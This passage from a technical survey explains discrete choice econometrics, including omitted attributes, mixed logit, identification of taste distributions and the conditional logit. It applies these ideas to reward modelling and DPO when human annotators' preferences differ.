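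A sign-based objective can still find the right order. It maximises how often the winner of a comparison has the higher log-ratio to the reference model. In the example with unequal noise, ranking B above A above C predicts 63.2% of choices correctly, compared with 60.4% for the Bradley–Terry ranking, so with enough data this objective puts B first, which is all that best-of-n requires. For KL-regularised training, Kallus notes that the resulting policy would be optimal for some reward whose differences have the right signs. He considers this valuable even though the policy may not be the best one for the true reward.

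Gradient methods need a smoothed score such as Horowitz's, which Kallus warns is not convex and may be very rough. Replacing the step function with the logistic loss instead gives DPO. DPO therefore already approximates the sign-based objective, but it also responds to the size of each majority, so it would put A first here.

*The Sign Estimator* (2025) provides some evidence that the choice of objective matters when people differ in their tastes. With 200,000 comparisons, the angle between the estimated and the average taste vector was about 63 degrees for the standard method and 41 degrees for a sign-based one, which is still a large error. The sign-based estimate also disagreed with the average tastes on about 40% fewer questions than the standard one.

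Relying on signs also means that close comparisons need many judgements. B beats A only 54% of the time, so it would take about 580 independent judgements of that pair for the majority to exceed one half by two standard errors. A network can pool similar comparisons, but pooling does not help if the noise favours one side. If the careless annotators tend to be lenient about harm, as the PluriHarms ratings suggest, the median error is not zero and the majority may prefer the worse response.

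## Unobserved differences in taste

Some travellers like to read on the train, and some live next to the station. When the data omit such an attribute, its contribution to utility becomes part of the error. If the omitted attribute is unrelated to the included ones, a linear regression would still estimate the other coefficients correctly, but a logit or probit would not. The logit or probit may still get the average partial effects right.

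### An omitted attribute

Suppose that utility depends on two unrelated attributes,

y* = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + ε,

where ε has the conventional standard deviation C (1 for probit, 1.814 for logit) and x₂ has mean zero. If the analyst does not observe x₂, the error is β₂x₂ + ε, with variance β₂²var(x₂) + C². The model still assumes a standard deviation of C, so the fit shrinks the coefficient of x₁ to λβ₁, where

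λ = 1/√(1 + β₂²var(x₂)/C²).

Yatchew and Griliches derived this in 1985 and called λ the rescaling factor. It is the same for every included attribute as long as x₂ is unrelated to all of them, so the ratios of the coefficients do not change. The formula does not account for the fact that adding β₂x₂ to the error also changes the error's shape.

Suppose a discount adds 1 to every traveller's logit index for taking the train. Half of the travellers like trains and start from an index of 2, and the other half start from −2. The discount raises the train's share from 88% to 95% in the first half and from 12% to 27% in the second. An analyst who cannot tell the halves apart sees the overall share rise from 50% to 61%. A logit fitted to these overall shares gives the discount a coefficient of 0.45, although it adds 1 to everyone's index. The estimated effect of 11 percentage points still equals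 the average of the effects in the two halves.

For probit, Jeffrey Wooldridge proved in 2002 that the average effect survives in this way if x₂ is normal. Let its variance be τ² and let ε be standard normal. Then β₂x₂ + ε is normal too, and among people with a given x₁ the share choosing option 1 is Φ(λβ₁x₁). That share is also the average of Φ(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂) over x₂, so

E[Φ(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂)] = Φ(λβ₁x₁).

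Differentiating both sides with respect to x₁ gives

E[β₁φ(β₁x₁ + β₂x₂)] = λβ₁φ(λβ₁x₁),

where φ is the normal density. The left side is the true partial effect of x₁, averaged over the omitted attribute. The right side is the partial effect from a probit that leaves the attribute out. They agree at every value of x₁. *Unobserved Heterogeneity and Estimation of Average Partial Effects* (2005) also derives average effects for omitted factors whose variance changes with the included attributes, and points out that a focus on average effects avoids the problems of scale that arise with coefficients.

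A logit has no such formula, because the sum of a normal variable and a logistic error is neither normal nor logistic. Cramer therefore simulated the logit case, using 100 samples of 3,000 people each. The attributes x₁ and x₂ each had a coefficient of 1 and the same variance as the error, so λ was 1/√2, or 0.71. The table compares logits with and without x₂.

| Distribution of x₂ | Coefficient of x₁, with x₂ | Without x₂ | Average effect of x₁, with x₂ | Without x₂ |
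|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 1.000 | 0.664 | 0.129 | 0.129 |
| Logistic | 1.001 | 0.680 | 0.131 | 0.131 |
| t with 6 degrees of freedom | 1.006 | 0.687 | 0.132 | 0.131 |
| Lognormal | 1.005 | 0.695 | 0.132 | 0.132 |
| Two values, split 20 to 80 | 0.997 | 0.677 | 0.130 | 0.130 |
| Two values, equally likely | 1.002 | 0.606 | 0.121 | 0.121 |

In the normal case the coefficient falls by a third. This is slightly more than the rescaling factor implies, because the error no longer has a logistic shape. The average effect does not change, because omitting x₂ moves the predicted probabilities towards one half, where the logistic curve is steepest, and the steeper slope makes up for the smaller coefficient. In one sample, the standard deviation of the predicted probabilities fell from 0.35 to 0.17.

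As in Cramer's other simulation, Stein's lemma guarantees this match because x₁ was normal, so it need not hold for skewed attributes. Probit has no such guarantee, because its likelihood does not match the covariance between the attributes and the choices, and Wooldridge's proof covers only a normal x₂. This may explain why *Is neglected heterogeneity really an issue in binary and fractional regression models?* finds that omitted attributes are harmless for the average effects in a logit but can bias them in a probit.

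Whether the omission matters therefore depends on how the estimates will be used. A railway that offers the discount to everyone needs only the average effect, and a bank ranking loan applicants needs only the order of their probabilities, which Cramer notes is preserved. But if the railway could tell the two halves apart and wanted to offer the discount only where it works best, it would need to know that the effect is 7 points in one half and 15 in the other. Cramer also warns against comparing coefficients between studies that leave out different variables. Medical statisticians have the same problem with randomised trials, where the estimated effect of a treatment can change when they add to the model a patient characteristic that is unrelated to who received the treatment.

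None of this applies if the omitted attribute is related to the included ones. Suppose people who like trains choose to live near a station and so pay lower fares. A model that omits their liking for trains then overstates how much low fares attract riders, as a linear regression would. According to *Specification Analysis for Quantal Choice Models*, the correct coefficients remain consistent when superfluous attributes are included.

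### Red buses and blue buses

An omitted attribute, such as a liking for trains, shifts a person's utility by a fixed amount. People may also weight the recorded attributes differently, which affects how they substitute between options when there are more than two.

In a logit with several options, the probability of choosing option j is

P(j) = e^(V_j) / Σ e^(V_k), summing over all available options k,

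where V_j is the systematic utility of option j. Dividing P(j) by P(k) leaves e^(V_j − V_k), which does not involve any other option. This is the independence of irrelevant alternatives, and the standard counterexample has a car and a red bus, each with half of the travellers. The operator then adds a blue bus that is identical except for its colour. The logit keeps the odds between the car and the red bus at one to one, and the two buses have equal utility, so it predicts that each of the three gets a third. In reality the car would keep half and the buses would get a quarter each.

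Now suppose there are two equally common types of traveller. Relative to the car, a bus has a utility of 3 for one type and −3 for the other, and each type chooses according to a logit.

| | Car | Red bus | Blue bus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bus lovers, before | 5% | 95% | – |
| Car lovers, before | 95% | 5% | – |
| Everyone, before | 50% | 50% | – |
| Bus lovers, after | 2% | 49% | 49% |
| Car lovers, after | 91% | 5% | 5% |
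| Everyone, after | 47% | 27% | 27% |

Within each type, the odds between the car and the red bus are the same before and after the blue bus arrives. In the whole population they rise from 1 to 1.75, because the blue bus takes most of its passengers from the red bus. If the utilities were 5 and −5, the car would keep 49.5% of travellers. Different tastes also allow different responses to prices. Ransom points out in *Preference Heterogeneity with Mixture Distributions* that a model with identical preferences gives everyone the same price elasticity.

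This is the idea of the mixed logit, which Boyd and Mellman and Cardell and Dunbar introduced in 1980. It averages logit probabilities over a distribution G of tastes:

P(j | x) = ∫ [ e^(x_j'β) / Σ e^(x_k'β) ] dG(β).

If G has a few discrete types, as in the bus example, the model is called a latent class model. If G is continuous, the integral usually has no closed form, so analysts approximate it by simulation. They choose trial values for the parameters of G, such as its means and variances, draw a few hundred values of β from it, compute the logit probabilities for each, and average them. They then adjust the parameters until the averages make the observed choices as likely as possible.

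### How flexible the mixture is

McFadden and Train (2000), in *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response*, proved that a mixed logit can approximate almost any random utility model. They assume that utility is a bounded, continuous function of the recorded and unrecorded attributes, that these attributes have a limited range, and that ties have probability zero. Under these assumptions, for any positive tolerance, some mixed logit has choice probabilities within that tolerance of the true ones in every choice set. Their proof approximates the true utility by a polynomial whose coefficients vary between people, then adds logit errors so small that they almost never change which option is best.

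The theorem guarantees that a good approximation exists, but not that an analyst will find it. McFadden and Train acknowledge that it gives no practical guidance on which distribution to use for G or how many polynomial terms to include, though they cite simulations in which fairly simple choices worked well. They also acknowledge that the approximating model's parameters may not be identified. If a polynomial described utility exactly, the best fit would have no logit error, and the estimated coefficients would grow without limit. McFadden and Train expect this to be rare, since any real specification misses something.

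They also offer a test for whether a model needs more mixing. The analyst fits an ordinary logit, then adds a variable for each attribute, equal to half the squared distance between an option's value and the average over the options, weighted by their predicted probabilities. If tastes for an attribute vary, people choose options with extreme values more often than the logit predicts, and the added variable becomes significant.

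Many applied models leave out the polynomial terms. *Approximating Choice Data by Discrete Choice Models*, a paper from August 2026, shows how much this can matter. Suppose three trains cost $10, $20 and $30. The model gives each train a constant shared by everyone, and only the weight on the fare varies between people. The utility of the $20 train minus the average utility of the other two is then the same for every traveller, because the fares cancel. If this difference is positive, nobody ranks the $20 train last, and if it is negative, nobody ranks it first. The model can't represent a population in which some people like the $20 train best and others like it least, except by treating their choices as noise.

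The general condition is that no option's attributes are a weighted average of the others', with weights that add up to one and may be negative. In practice, the number of attributes must be at least the number of options minus one. The paper's application to DVD sales has four options but only two attributes. Half of the 24 possible rankings can't be approximated well, and no version of the linear model allows much substitution between products 1 and 3, or between 2 and 4.

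They then imagine a shop that has to drop product 1 or product 2. Product 3 earns the most per sale, and option 4 is buying nothing.

| Share of customers | Ranking, best first |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3, nothing, 1, 2 |
| 25% | 1, 3, 2, nothing |
| 25% | 2, nothing, 3, 1 |

Dropping product 1 would be good for the shop, because product 1's buyers would switch to product 3. The linear mixed logit cannot predict that switch. It may predict that buyers of product 2 would move to the other products. If the shop followed that prediction, it would drop product 2 and lose a quarter of its customers. Adding squares and interactions of the attributes would satisfy the condition, but the model would then have more taste parameters to estimate from the same data.

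### Results that depend on the assumed distribution

An analyst who uses a mixed logit also has to choose a family for G, usually normal or lognormal. The choice can change the fit a great deal, as it did in the Danish survey that Hess and Rose analysed. It can also have unintended implications. For example, if the weight on an hour saved is normal with a mean and standard deviation of 1, the model implies that 16% of travellers prefer longer journeys.

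Economists met this problem earlier in models of duration, such as how long people stay unemployed. Suppose half of the unemployed have a 50% chance of finding a job each month and the other half have a 10% chance. In the first month, 30% find one. Most of those still unemployed are from the slower half, so the rate falls to 24% in the second month and 19% in the third, although nobody's chances have changed. The same figures would arise if everyone were alike and grew less employable with time. The distribution an analyst assumes for the unrecorded differences therefore affects how much of the decline they attribute to each explanation.

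Singer and Heckman (1984), in *A Method for Minimizing the Impact of Distributional Assumptions in Econometric Models*, found that estimates from such models were very sensitive to this assumption. They proposed estimating the distribution too, by nonparametric maximum likelihood. In effect, the estimated population consists of a few types, and the data determine how many there are, how they differ and how common each one is. For a sample of unemployed workers, this estimator gave results consistent with the standard theory of job search, while the conventional estimators did not. This agreement does not prove the new estimates right, but the change in results does show that the earlier conclusions depended on the assumed distribution.

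Estimating the distribution has limits too. In a common duration model, someone with attributes x and an unrecorded factor θ is still unemployed at time t with probability

exp(−θ·e^(x'β)·Z(t)),

where Z is an increasing function of time. If everyone has θ = 1, the share still unemployed is exp(−e^(x'β)·Z(t)). Now double the coefficients and replace Z by its square. There is a distribution of θ for which the average of exp(−θu) is exp(−√u), and with that distribution the share still unemployed is exactly the same as before. A population of identical people is therefore indistinguishable from a very diverse one in which every coefficient is twice as large.

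Heckman and Taber review the general result in *Econometric mixture models and more general models for unobservables in duration analysis*. If one set of coefficients fits, any larger multiple of it also fits, with a suitable distribution of θ. Assuming that θ has a finite mean leaves only one of these sets. The coefficients therefore depend on an assumption that no finite sample can test.

*Duration Dependence and Nonparametric Heterogeneity* reports that many researchers allow only two types or stop adding types when they run into computational problems. Its simulations showed large biases when the analyst left both the distribution of types and the effect of time unrestricted. Penalising models with many types reduced the bias.

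### What identifies the distribution of tastes

The train in the earlier example is cheaper but slower than the car. Assume here that each traveller has their own dollar value of an hour and makes no errors. If 20% take the train when it saves $10 per extra hour, 50% at $20 and 80% at $30, then 30% of travellers value an hour at between $10 and $20, and another 30% at between $20 and $30. The data do not show how people are spread within those ranges, or how high the values of the remaining 20% go. Observing choices at another level of saving adds one point on the distribution.

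With more attributes, person i picks option 1 when x'β_i is positive. Each x divides the space of possible tastes with a plane, and the share picking option 1 is the share of people on one side. Changing x rotates the plane. Hidehiko Ichimura and Scott Thompson proved in 1998 that the shares for all possible planes determine the whole distribution of tastes, up to each person's scale, if everyone's tastes lie in the same half of the space. This condition holds if, for example, everybody dislikes higher fares.

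Without some such restriction, opposite tastes can cancel. If half of a population has tastes β and the other half has tastes −β, then half of the population picks option 1 whatever the attributes are, so the data look the same for every β. *Adaptive estimation in the nonparametric random coefficients binary choice model by needlet* (2011) describes this problem and a more practical one, that real attributes never vary in every direction.

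Adding a logistic error makes identification possible with less variation. Jeremy Fox and three co-authors proved in 2012 that a mixed logit's taste distribution is identified even if the attributes vary only within a limited range, as long as they vary continuously. To see how, take one attribute x with a random weight β_i and a known constant a. For small x, the share picking option 1 is

E[σ(a + β_i·x)] = σ(a) + σ'(a)·E[β_i]·x + ½σ''(a)·E[β_i²]·x² + …

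We can recover the average taste from the slope of this curve at zero, the average squared taste from its curvature, and so on, provided that the derivatives of σ at a are not zero. *Identification of Random Coefficient Latent Utility Models* (2020) also recovers the moments of the taste distribution from derivatives of the choice probabilities. If tastes are normal, the means and covariances determine the whole distribution. Otherwise, different distributions can share the same moments up to any given order, and each further moment requires a higher derivative, which is harder to estimate.

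Identification of this kind can be very weak. Suppose again that the weight on an hour saved is normal with a mean and standard deviation of 1 in one population. In a second population with the same mean and variance, half of the people don't care about time and the other half have a weight of 2. With logistic errors and no constant, an option that saves one hour gets 69.7% of the first population and 69.0% of the second. It would take about 21,000 choices for the difference to exceed two standard errors. If the option saves four hours, the shares are 82% and 75%, and a few hundred choices could distinguish them.

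*Semiparametric Identification and Fisher Information* (2016) shows that even if every other part of a mixed logit is known, no estimator of the distribution function or the quantiles of tastes can converge at the logit's usual rate. An analyst can therefore estimate the average taste much more reliably than the share of people who would pay more than $20 to save an hour. Recovering the distribution is like sharpening a blurred photograph, and *Nonparametric estimation in random coefficients binary choice models* (2009) uses similar methods. *Nonparametric maximum likelihood methods for binary response models with random coefficients* (2018) instead applies Singer and Heckman's approach to binary choices.

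Varied choice sets also help identify differences in taste. An ordinary logit fits a single set of shares, such as 50% for the car and 25% for each bus, as well as a mixed logit does, because it can give the car a higher constant. Their predictions differ when the blue bus stops running. The ordinary logit predicts that two thirds of its passengers will switch to the car, but if people have strong tastes for buses or cars, nearly all of those passengers will take the red bus.

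Repeated choices by the same person help even when the options do not change. Suppose half of travellers take the train on any given day. Everyone might have a 50% chance of taking it, or half of them might have a 90% chance and the rest 10%. One day's data fit both cases, but over two days, 25% of people would take the train twice in the first case and 41% in the second, if each person's errors on the two days are independent.

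Researchers can also ask people what they would do. Méango, Henry and colleagues (2025), in *Combining stated and revealed preferences, matched and unmatched*, give the example of job-seekers who state their chance of accepting various offers. Someone who answers 90% for every offer has different tastes from someone who answers 90% only when the wage is high, even if both exaggerate. The researchers use such answers to sort people into types, then study actual choices within each type. In American data on retirement, stated intentions implied that poor health raises the chance of being out of work by about 24 percentage points. Estimates that combined stated intentions with actual choices were smaller and close to those from actual choices alone.

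### Two choices by the same person

Repeated choices also allow an analyst to remove some differences between people without estimating their distribution. Suppose that person i takes the train on occasion t with probability

σ(α_i + x_it'β),

where α_i is that person's liking for trains. It can be related to the attributes in any way, as when train lovers live near stations.

The obvious method is to estimate a separate α_i for each person along with β. But each new person in the data brings a new parameter, so these estimates never become precise, and their errors spread to β. Jerzy Neyman and Elizabeth Scott identified this as the incidental parameters problem in 1948. With two choices per person its size is easy to work out. People who make the same choice twice fit perfectly with an infinite α_i, so they have no effect on β. For someone who drives first and takes the train second, the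 likelihood is highest when α_i is minus the average of x_i1'b and x_i2'b. Substituting this gives a log-likelihood of

2·log σ((x_i2 − x_i1)'b/2).

Among people who switch, the true probability of switching in this direction is σ((x_i2 − x_i1)'β). Therefore b/2 converges to β, and b converges to 2β. This error shrinks with more choices per person, but not with more people.

Gary Chamberlain's conditional logit, from 1980, avoids the problem by using that last probability directly. The chance of driving first and taking the train second is proportional to e^(α_i + x_i2'β), and the chance of the opposite order is proportional to e^(α_i + x_i1'β), with the same denominator. Among people who switch, the share who switch to the train is therefore

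e^(α_i + x_i2'β) / (e^(α_i + x_i1'β) + e^(α_i + x_i2'β)) = σ((x_i2 − x_i1)'β),

and α_i has disappeared. The analyst keeps only the people who switched and fits an ordinary logit to the changes in their attributes.

For example, suppose a fare cut between two trips raises the index by 0.5. Among travellers whose index was 0 on the first trip, half switch on the second, and 62% of those switch to the train. Among travellers whose index was 3 on the first trip, only about 7% switch, but again 62% of those switch to the train.

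The method needs no assumption about how α_i is distributed. Vuong shows in *Misspecification and Conditional Maximum Likelihood Estimation* that conditional likelihood estimates in general remain consistent when the model for the conditioning variables is wrong, though they are usually less precise. Here the analyst conditions on how many times each person took the train, and precision falls because everyone who never switched drops out. Attributes that don't change between a person's two trips also drop out. The method removes only differences in α_i, so it doesn't help if people give different weights to the fare. It still assumes logistic errors that are independent between the two trips.

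Charles Manski's 1987 version drops the logistic assumption. It requires only that each person's error has the same distribution on both occasions, given α_i and the attributes. Each person is then more likely to take the train on the occasion with the higher index. The chance of switching to the train minus the chance of switching away equals the probability of taking it on the second occasion minus the probability on the first, so most people who switch do so in the direction the index moved. Manski applies maximum score to these people, with the change in attributes in place of x. The error distribution can have any shape, and the error can be noisier for some people than for others. But a person's error can't become less noisy between the trips, as it might for a tourist who has learned the timetable. The estimator also has the slow cube-root rate of maximum score, and it uses only the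 people who switch.

Chamberlain (2010) proved that with two choices per person and errors that are independent over time and have a known distribution, β can be estimated at the usual root-n rate only if that distribution is logistic. With other distributions, β may not even be identified if the attributes have a limited range. In the fare example with probit errors, 69% of the switchers who start from an index of 0 switch to the train, compared with 79% of those who start from 2. The share now depends on α_i, so β can't be recovered from it alone. The conditional logit therefore needs the logistic distribution, which is a matter of convenience in most choice models.

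Even if β is known, panel data may not show how many people would respond to a fare cut. Someone who drove both times might be almost indifferent or might never consider the train, and the conditional logit does not distinguish between the two. It can therefore estimate the coefficient without giving the average effect, while a logit with an omitted attribute can get the average effect right and the coefficient wrong. *Nonlinear Panel Data Models* (Imbens and Wooldridge, 2008) describes a similar split in the literature, where some researchers leave the differences between people unrestricted and estimate coefficients, sometimes only up to scale, while others restrict those differences and estimate partial effects.

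Liu, Poirier and Shiu (2021), in *Identification and Estimation of Average Partial Effects in Semiparametric Binary Response Panel*, combine the two approaches. They first estimate β with a conditional logit or a smoothed version of Manski's estimator. To get average effects, they assume that the distribution of α_i depends on a person's attributes only through an index, such as the average fare that person faced. Under this assumption, people with the same average fare but different fares on a given day have the same distribution of tastes for trains, so comparing their choices shows how many respond to the fare.

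## Annotators who want different things

Suppose that 60% of annotators prefer response A to response B by 2 logit units, and the other 40% prefer B by 4. The first group chooses A 88% of the time and the second group 2% of the time, so A wins 53.6% of all comparisons. A Bradley–Terry model trained on the pooled data gives A a reward 0.14 higher than B's. But A's average utility is 0.4 lower than B's (0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 4 = −0.4). If the reference model produces both responses equally often and τ = 0.1, the policy trained on the fitted reward produces A about 4 times as often as B, while one trained on average utility would produce B about 55 times as often as A.

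More data would not change this. The second group's preference is twice as strong as the first group's, but its choices are only slightly more one-sided (98% versus 88%) because the logistic curve is nearly flat that far from zero.

### A voting rule inside the reward model

In a balanced design, Bradley–Terry scores rank responses by how many comparisons they win. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, identified this as the Borda count, a voting rule that scores each response by its chance of beating another response picked at random, averaged over annotators.

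If people choose without error, each person's contribution to a response's Borda count is the share of responses they rank below it. Someone who badly needs a response therefore adds no more to its count than someone who only slightly prefers it to the others. *The Sign Estimator* describes the same bias, in which standard training gives weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little.

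Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its users come from richer families and would slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on their votes makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which helps them a little but greatly harms the students who need the money.

The fitted order matches average utility if people's deviations from the average are independent between responses and have the same distribution for each. The Pell Grant response doesn't meet this condition, because opinions differ much more about it than about the others. Even if a majority prefers the response with the higher average utility in every pair, the Borda count can still rank the responses differently from average utility.

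The rule can also favour a response that nobody likes much. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example with three equally common types of reader.

| Summary | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 | Average utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Medium | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Long | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average utility, but it beats each of the others 50.3% of the time, so a Bradley–Terry model ranks it first. The researchers found a similar pattern in a Pew survey that asked 5,101 Americans how likely they were to consider an electric car. The Borda count put the third of the four answers first, although Republicans, Democrats and everyone else each ranked it second or third. The fourth answer, "not at all likely", had the highest average reward. The researchers estimated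 these rewards from each group's answers, so the comparison depends on their choice model.

Annotators can also differ because the developer gave them different instructions. Half of the comparisons in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset are about which response is more helpful, and half are about which is less harmful. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested reward models on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer. A model trained only on the helpfulness half scored the harmful answer above a safe one 52% of the time. The rate was 4% for a model trained on the harmlessness half and 25% for one trained on both.

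They then trained models that give each response a distribution of utilities instead of a single score. Ranking responses by the bottom 1% of that distribution cut the rate at which the best version preferred the harmful answer from 32% to 13%, with little loss of accuracy on ordinary prompts. The method uses anonymous comparisons and assumes that the distribution is either normal or spread over a fixed grid of values. It also assumes that a person's utilities for two responses are unrelated, which is false when people like one response for the same reason they dislike the other.

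### What anonymous comparisons cannot show

Shirali and colleagues assume that each type of person has its own reward function and chooses according to a Bradley–Terry model. They want one policy for everybody, and propose the usual KL-regularised policy with the reward averaged across people.

They argue for the average because the level of anyone's utility cannot be inferred from their choices. In the opening example, the first group might have utilities of 2 for A and 0 for B, and the second group 0 and 4. A rule that maximises the utility of the worst-off group would pick B if we added 5 to both of the first group's utilities, and A if we added 5 to both of the second group's. Neither change affects what either group would choose. A weighted sum avoids the problem because adding a constant to one group's utilities raises every response's total by the same amount. They prove that, under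 mild conditions, only weighted sums have this property among rules that score each response from its own rewards. They choose equal weights because any others would need a justification.

Pooled comparisons cannot identify this policy. A population in which everyone prefers A by 0.14 would produce the same 53.6% as the divided population, but its average utility favours A. To prove this in general, they start from any population, multiply everyone's rewards by a large number γ, and add indifferent people until the original population makes up a share of 1/γ. The average rewards stay the same, but the choices approach coin tosses as γ grows, whichever response is best on average. For example, if 1% of people prefer B by 40 units and the rest are indifferent, B's average lead is 0.4 but it wins only 50.5% of comparisons. Therefore, no fixed sample size can guarantee a better-than-random guess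 at the ranking for every population with the same average rewards. The result holds for any continuous link function.

The proof lets each type assign any reward to any response. Econometricians would usually restrict tastes more, which can make the average identifiable. Suppose A and B differ in one feature, such as length, and everyone's utility is linear in it. A response three tenths of the way from B to A then leads B by 0.6 in the first group and trails it by 1.2 in the second. It beats B only 48.0% of the time, so B wins this comparison even though it loses to A. When the differences are small, the logistic curve is almost straight, so choice shares reflect average utility. Detecting this reversal would take about 2,500 comparisons, and the conclusion depends on linear utility.

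### Two comparisons from the same person

Repeated choices helped identify differences in taste among travellers, and they do the same for annotators. If everyone in the divided population compared A and B twice, with independent errors, 46.6% would choose A both times, compared with 28.7% if everyone had the same 53.6% chance of choosing A. The difference, 0.179, is the variance between people in the probability of choosing A.

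*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) works out what each kind of data can show without assuming a link function. An even split in anonymous comparisons could mean that every annotator is torn, that there are two lasting camps, or that nobody has a preference but everyone had to choose. Repeated answers from the same person reveal the camps, and an option to abstain reveals the lack of preference. In the paper's simulations, only data with both features reliably separated the three cases. Repeated answers are less informative if people remember what they said, because someone who chose at random may repeat that choice and appear to have a firm opinion.

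Shirali and colleagues use pairs of comparisons to correct DPO. Let h be the average reward gap between a and b, which DPO represents by τ times the difference in log-ratios, and let V be the variance of that gap between people. Expanding the logistic curve around h gives

P(a beats b) ≈ σ(h) + (α/2)·σ''(h)·V, with α = 1.

Ordinary DPO sets α to zero. They prove that the usual estimators, which minimise a loss summed over comparisons, cannot recover V from anonymous data. If each person makes two comparisons, a second network can learn the probability that the same person prefers a particular response in each. Entering the same comparison twice into this network gives the variance of the choice probability, and dividing that by σ'(h)² gives an estimate of V. People therefore don't have to answer the same question twice, but the network has to generalise from pairs of different questions.

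The correction is approximate and least accurate where preferences are strong. In the divided population V is 8.64, but the formula gives about 3.1 at the true average gap, because someone who prefers B by 4 units and someone who prefers it by 8 both choose it almost every time. Starting from equal rewards, training with α = 1 would still move towards A. With α = 2 it would put B ahead by 0.31, close to the true 0.4. This may explain why the paper's experiments worked better with α above 1.

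Those experiments used 40 prompts and 40 possible responses arranged in a circle, with three types of simulated annotator. The responses that were best on average lay about ten steps to either side of the prompt's position, but DPO favoured those in the middle. The corrected version favoured the best responses at α = 1 and came closer to the optimal policy as α increased.

They also consider much richer data, in which one person of every type judges each comparison. If the types are equally common, the average reward then follows from the unanimous comparisons alone:

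P(a beats b | unanimous) = σ(n·h),

where n is the number of types. The formula holds because multiplying the odds of independent logistic choices adds up the reward gaps. To apply it to the divided population, take panels of three people from the first group and two from the second. Only about one panel in 540 would be unanimous, but 88% of those would choose B, as σ(5 × 0.4) implies. Like the conditional logit, the method removes unwanted differences by discarding data, and it depends on the logistic distribution.

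Most of the data go unused, and Shirali and colleagues prove that this is unavoidable for methods that train the policy directly. With more than three annotator types, any loss that converges to the right policy and depends on the responses only through the policy and the reference model must ignore every comparison on which the types disagree. They propose instead to train a reward model for each type, average the rewards, and relabel the data using the average.

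They tested the unanimous method on Llama-3-8B, using prompts and responses from HH-RLHF and three simulated annotator types, who preferred long, short and medium-length text. The share of test pairs ranked in order of average reward rose from 89.6% to 93.9% for reward models, and from 67.4% to 71.7% for DPO. The simulated annotators judged each pair repeatedly until they agreed, and these gains don't account for the cost of the discarded judgements. They tested the two-comparison correction, which would be much cheaper to use, only in the circular simulation.

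### How much average utility a method can lose

If a developer has only anonymous comparisons, the next best thing is a limit on the damage. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure it by distortion, which is the highest average utility that any permitted policy could achieve, divided by the average utility that the method achieves, in the worst possible population. Everyone's utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a gap of 1 is worth g logit units to everyone. With one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below

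(g/2)·(1 + e^(−g))/(1 − e^(−g)).

This is 1.08 for g = 1, 2.53 for g = 5 and 5.0 for g = 10. When g is small, choices are noisy but nearly proportional to utility gaps, so averaging over many people recovers intensity. When g is large, almost everyone chooses their favourite almost every time, and the intensity disappears from the data.

To see how the loss arises, let g = 5 and suppose that 19.9% of people get a utility of 1 from one special response and 0 from all others. Everyone else gets 0 from the special response and 0.1 from each of the others. The minority's strong preferences then exactly offset the majority's weak ones, so every response wins half of its comparisons. The special response has an average utility of 0.199 and the others 0.080, but no method can tell from the data which response is special. With many responses, a method will almost certainly choose one of the others.

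Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee. It looks for a policy whose responses win at least half the time against those of any other policy within the KL budget. Reward-model training and DPO do worse. Without a KL limit, their distortion is at least about g when g is large, and at most the square of the expression above. With a KL limit, their distortion can grow exponentially in g if the mix of responses being compared is very different from the mix the reference model produces.

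These are worst cases, so the method with the better guarantee does not necessarily choose better in a particular population. With only A and B to choose from and no KL limit, Nash learning also picks A in the divided population, because A wins 53.6% of the time. If we scale the utilities so that the first group gets 0.5 from A, the second gets 1 from B, and each gets 0 from the other option, the average utility is 0.3 for A and 0.4 for B, so B's average is 1.33 times A's. This ratio also depends on where we set zero. Adding 0.5 to both of the first group's utilities changes nobody's choices but reduces the ratio to 1.17.

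A developer who knows something about the users can do better by giving different people different responses. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend the optimal guarantee to every group on a list fixed in advance, even when the groups overlap. To test the method, they treated people's ratings of four coffees as utilities and used them to simulate one comparison per person. In the group that fared worst, the method's average distortion was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. If a group's members share a favourite response that the KL limit allows, the method's distortion for that group approaches 1.

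### Discovering the types

The developer may not know which groups matter. Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, therefore fit a latent class model. Their algorithm, EM-DPO, trains a separate policy for each latent group. It starts with a guess at the policies and computes the probability that each annotator belongs to each group. It then retrains every policy with DPO, weighting each annotator's comparisons by those probabilities, and repeats the two steps. In the divided population, an annotator who chooses B once has an 85% chance of belonging to the second group.

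They also ask when such types are identifiable, assuming rewards are linear in known features. One comparison per person is not enough, because opposite tastes β and −β can cancel, as in the econometricians' binary choice models with random tastes. Asking each person to choose the best of three responses solves this. Suppose half of the annotators put response A ahead of two equally good rivals by 2 units, and the other half put it behind them by 2. A then gets 42.5% of the choices, compared with 33.3% if everyone were indifferent. Their proof relies on the mixed logit identification result of Fox and his co-authors, in which a known constant has the same effect as the second rival here. The proof also requires the features to vary enough.

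The proof that binary choices fail covers only people who make one comparison each, although the paper's subtitle refers to "the necessity of ternary preferences". Two linked comparisons would also reveal the opposite camps. The counterexample does not matter for a policy based on average utility, because β and −β average to zero whatever β is. The distribution of tastes does matter for personalised policies, and for the single policy that Chidambaram and colleagues build from them. That policy minimises the largest regret of any type, where a type's regret is the reward it loses compared with its own best policy. Because regret is a difference between two rewards of the same type, it does not depend on arbitrary constants, unlike the worst-off rule.

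EM-DPO assumes a finite number of annotator types, and the developer has to choose that number. Shirali and colleagues object that the method isn't guaranteed to find the right types. The identification result shows only that sufficiently varied data would distinguish one distribution of linear tastes from another, not that a neural network will find the true types in a finite dataset.

Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, borrow the mixed logit more directly. They replace DPO's fixed temperature with a random one, t, so that

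P(a beats b) = E[σ(t·(h(a) − h(b)))],

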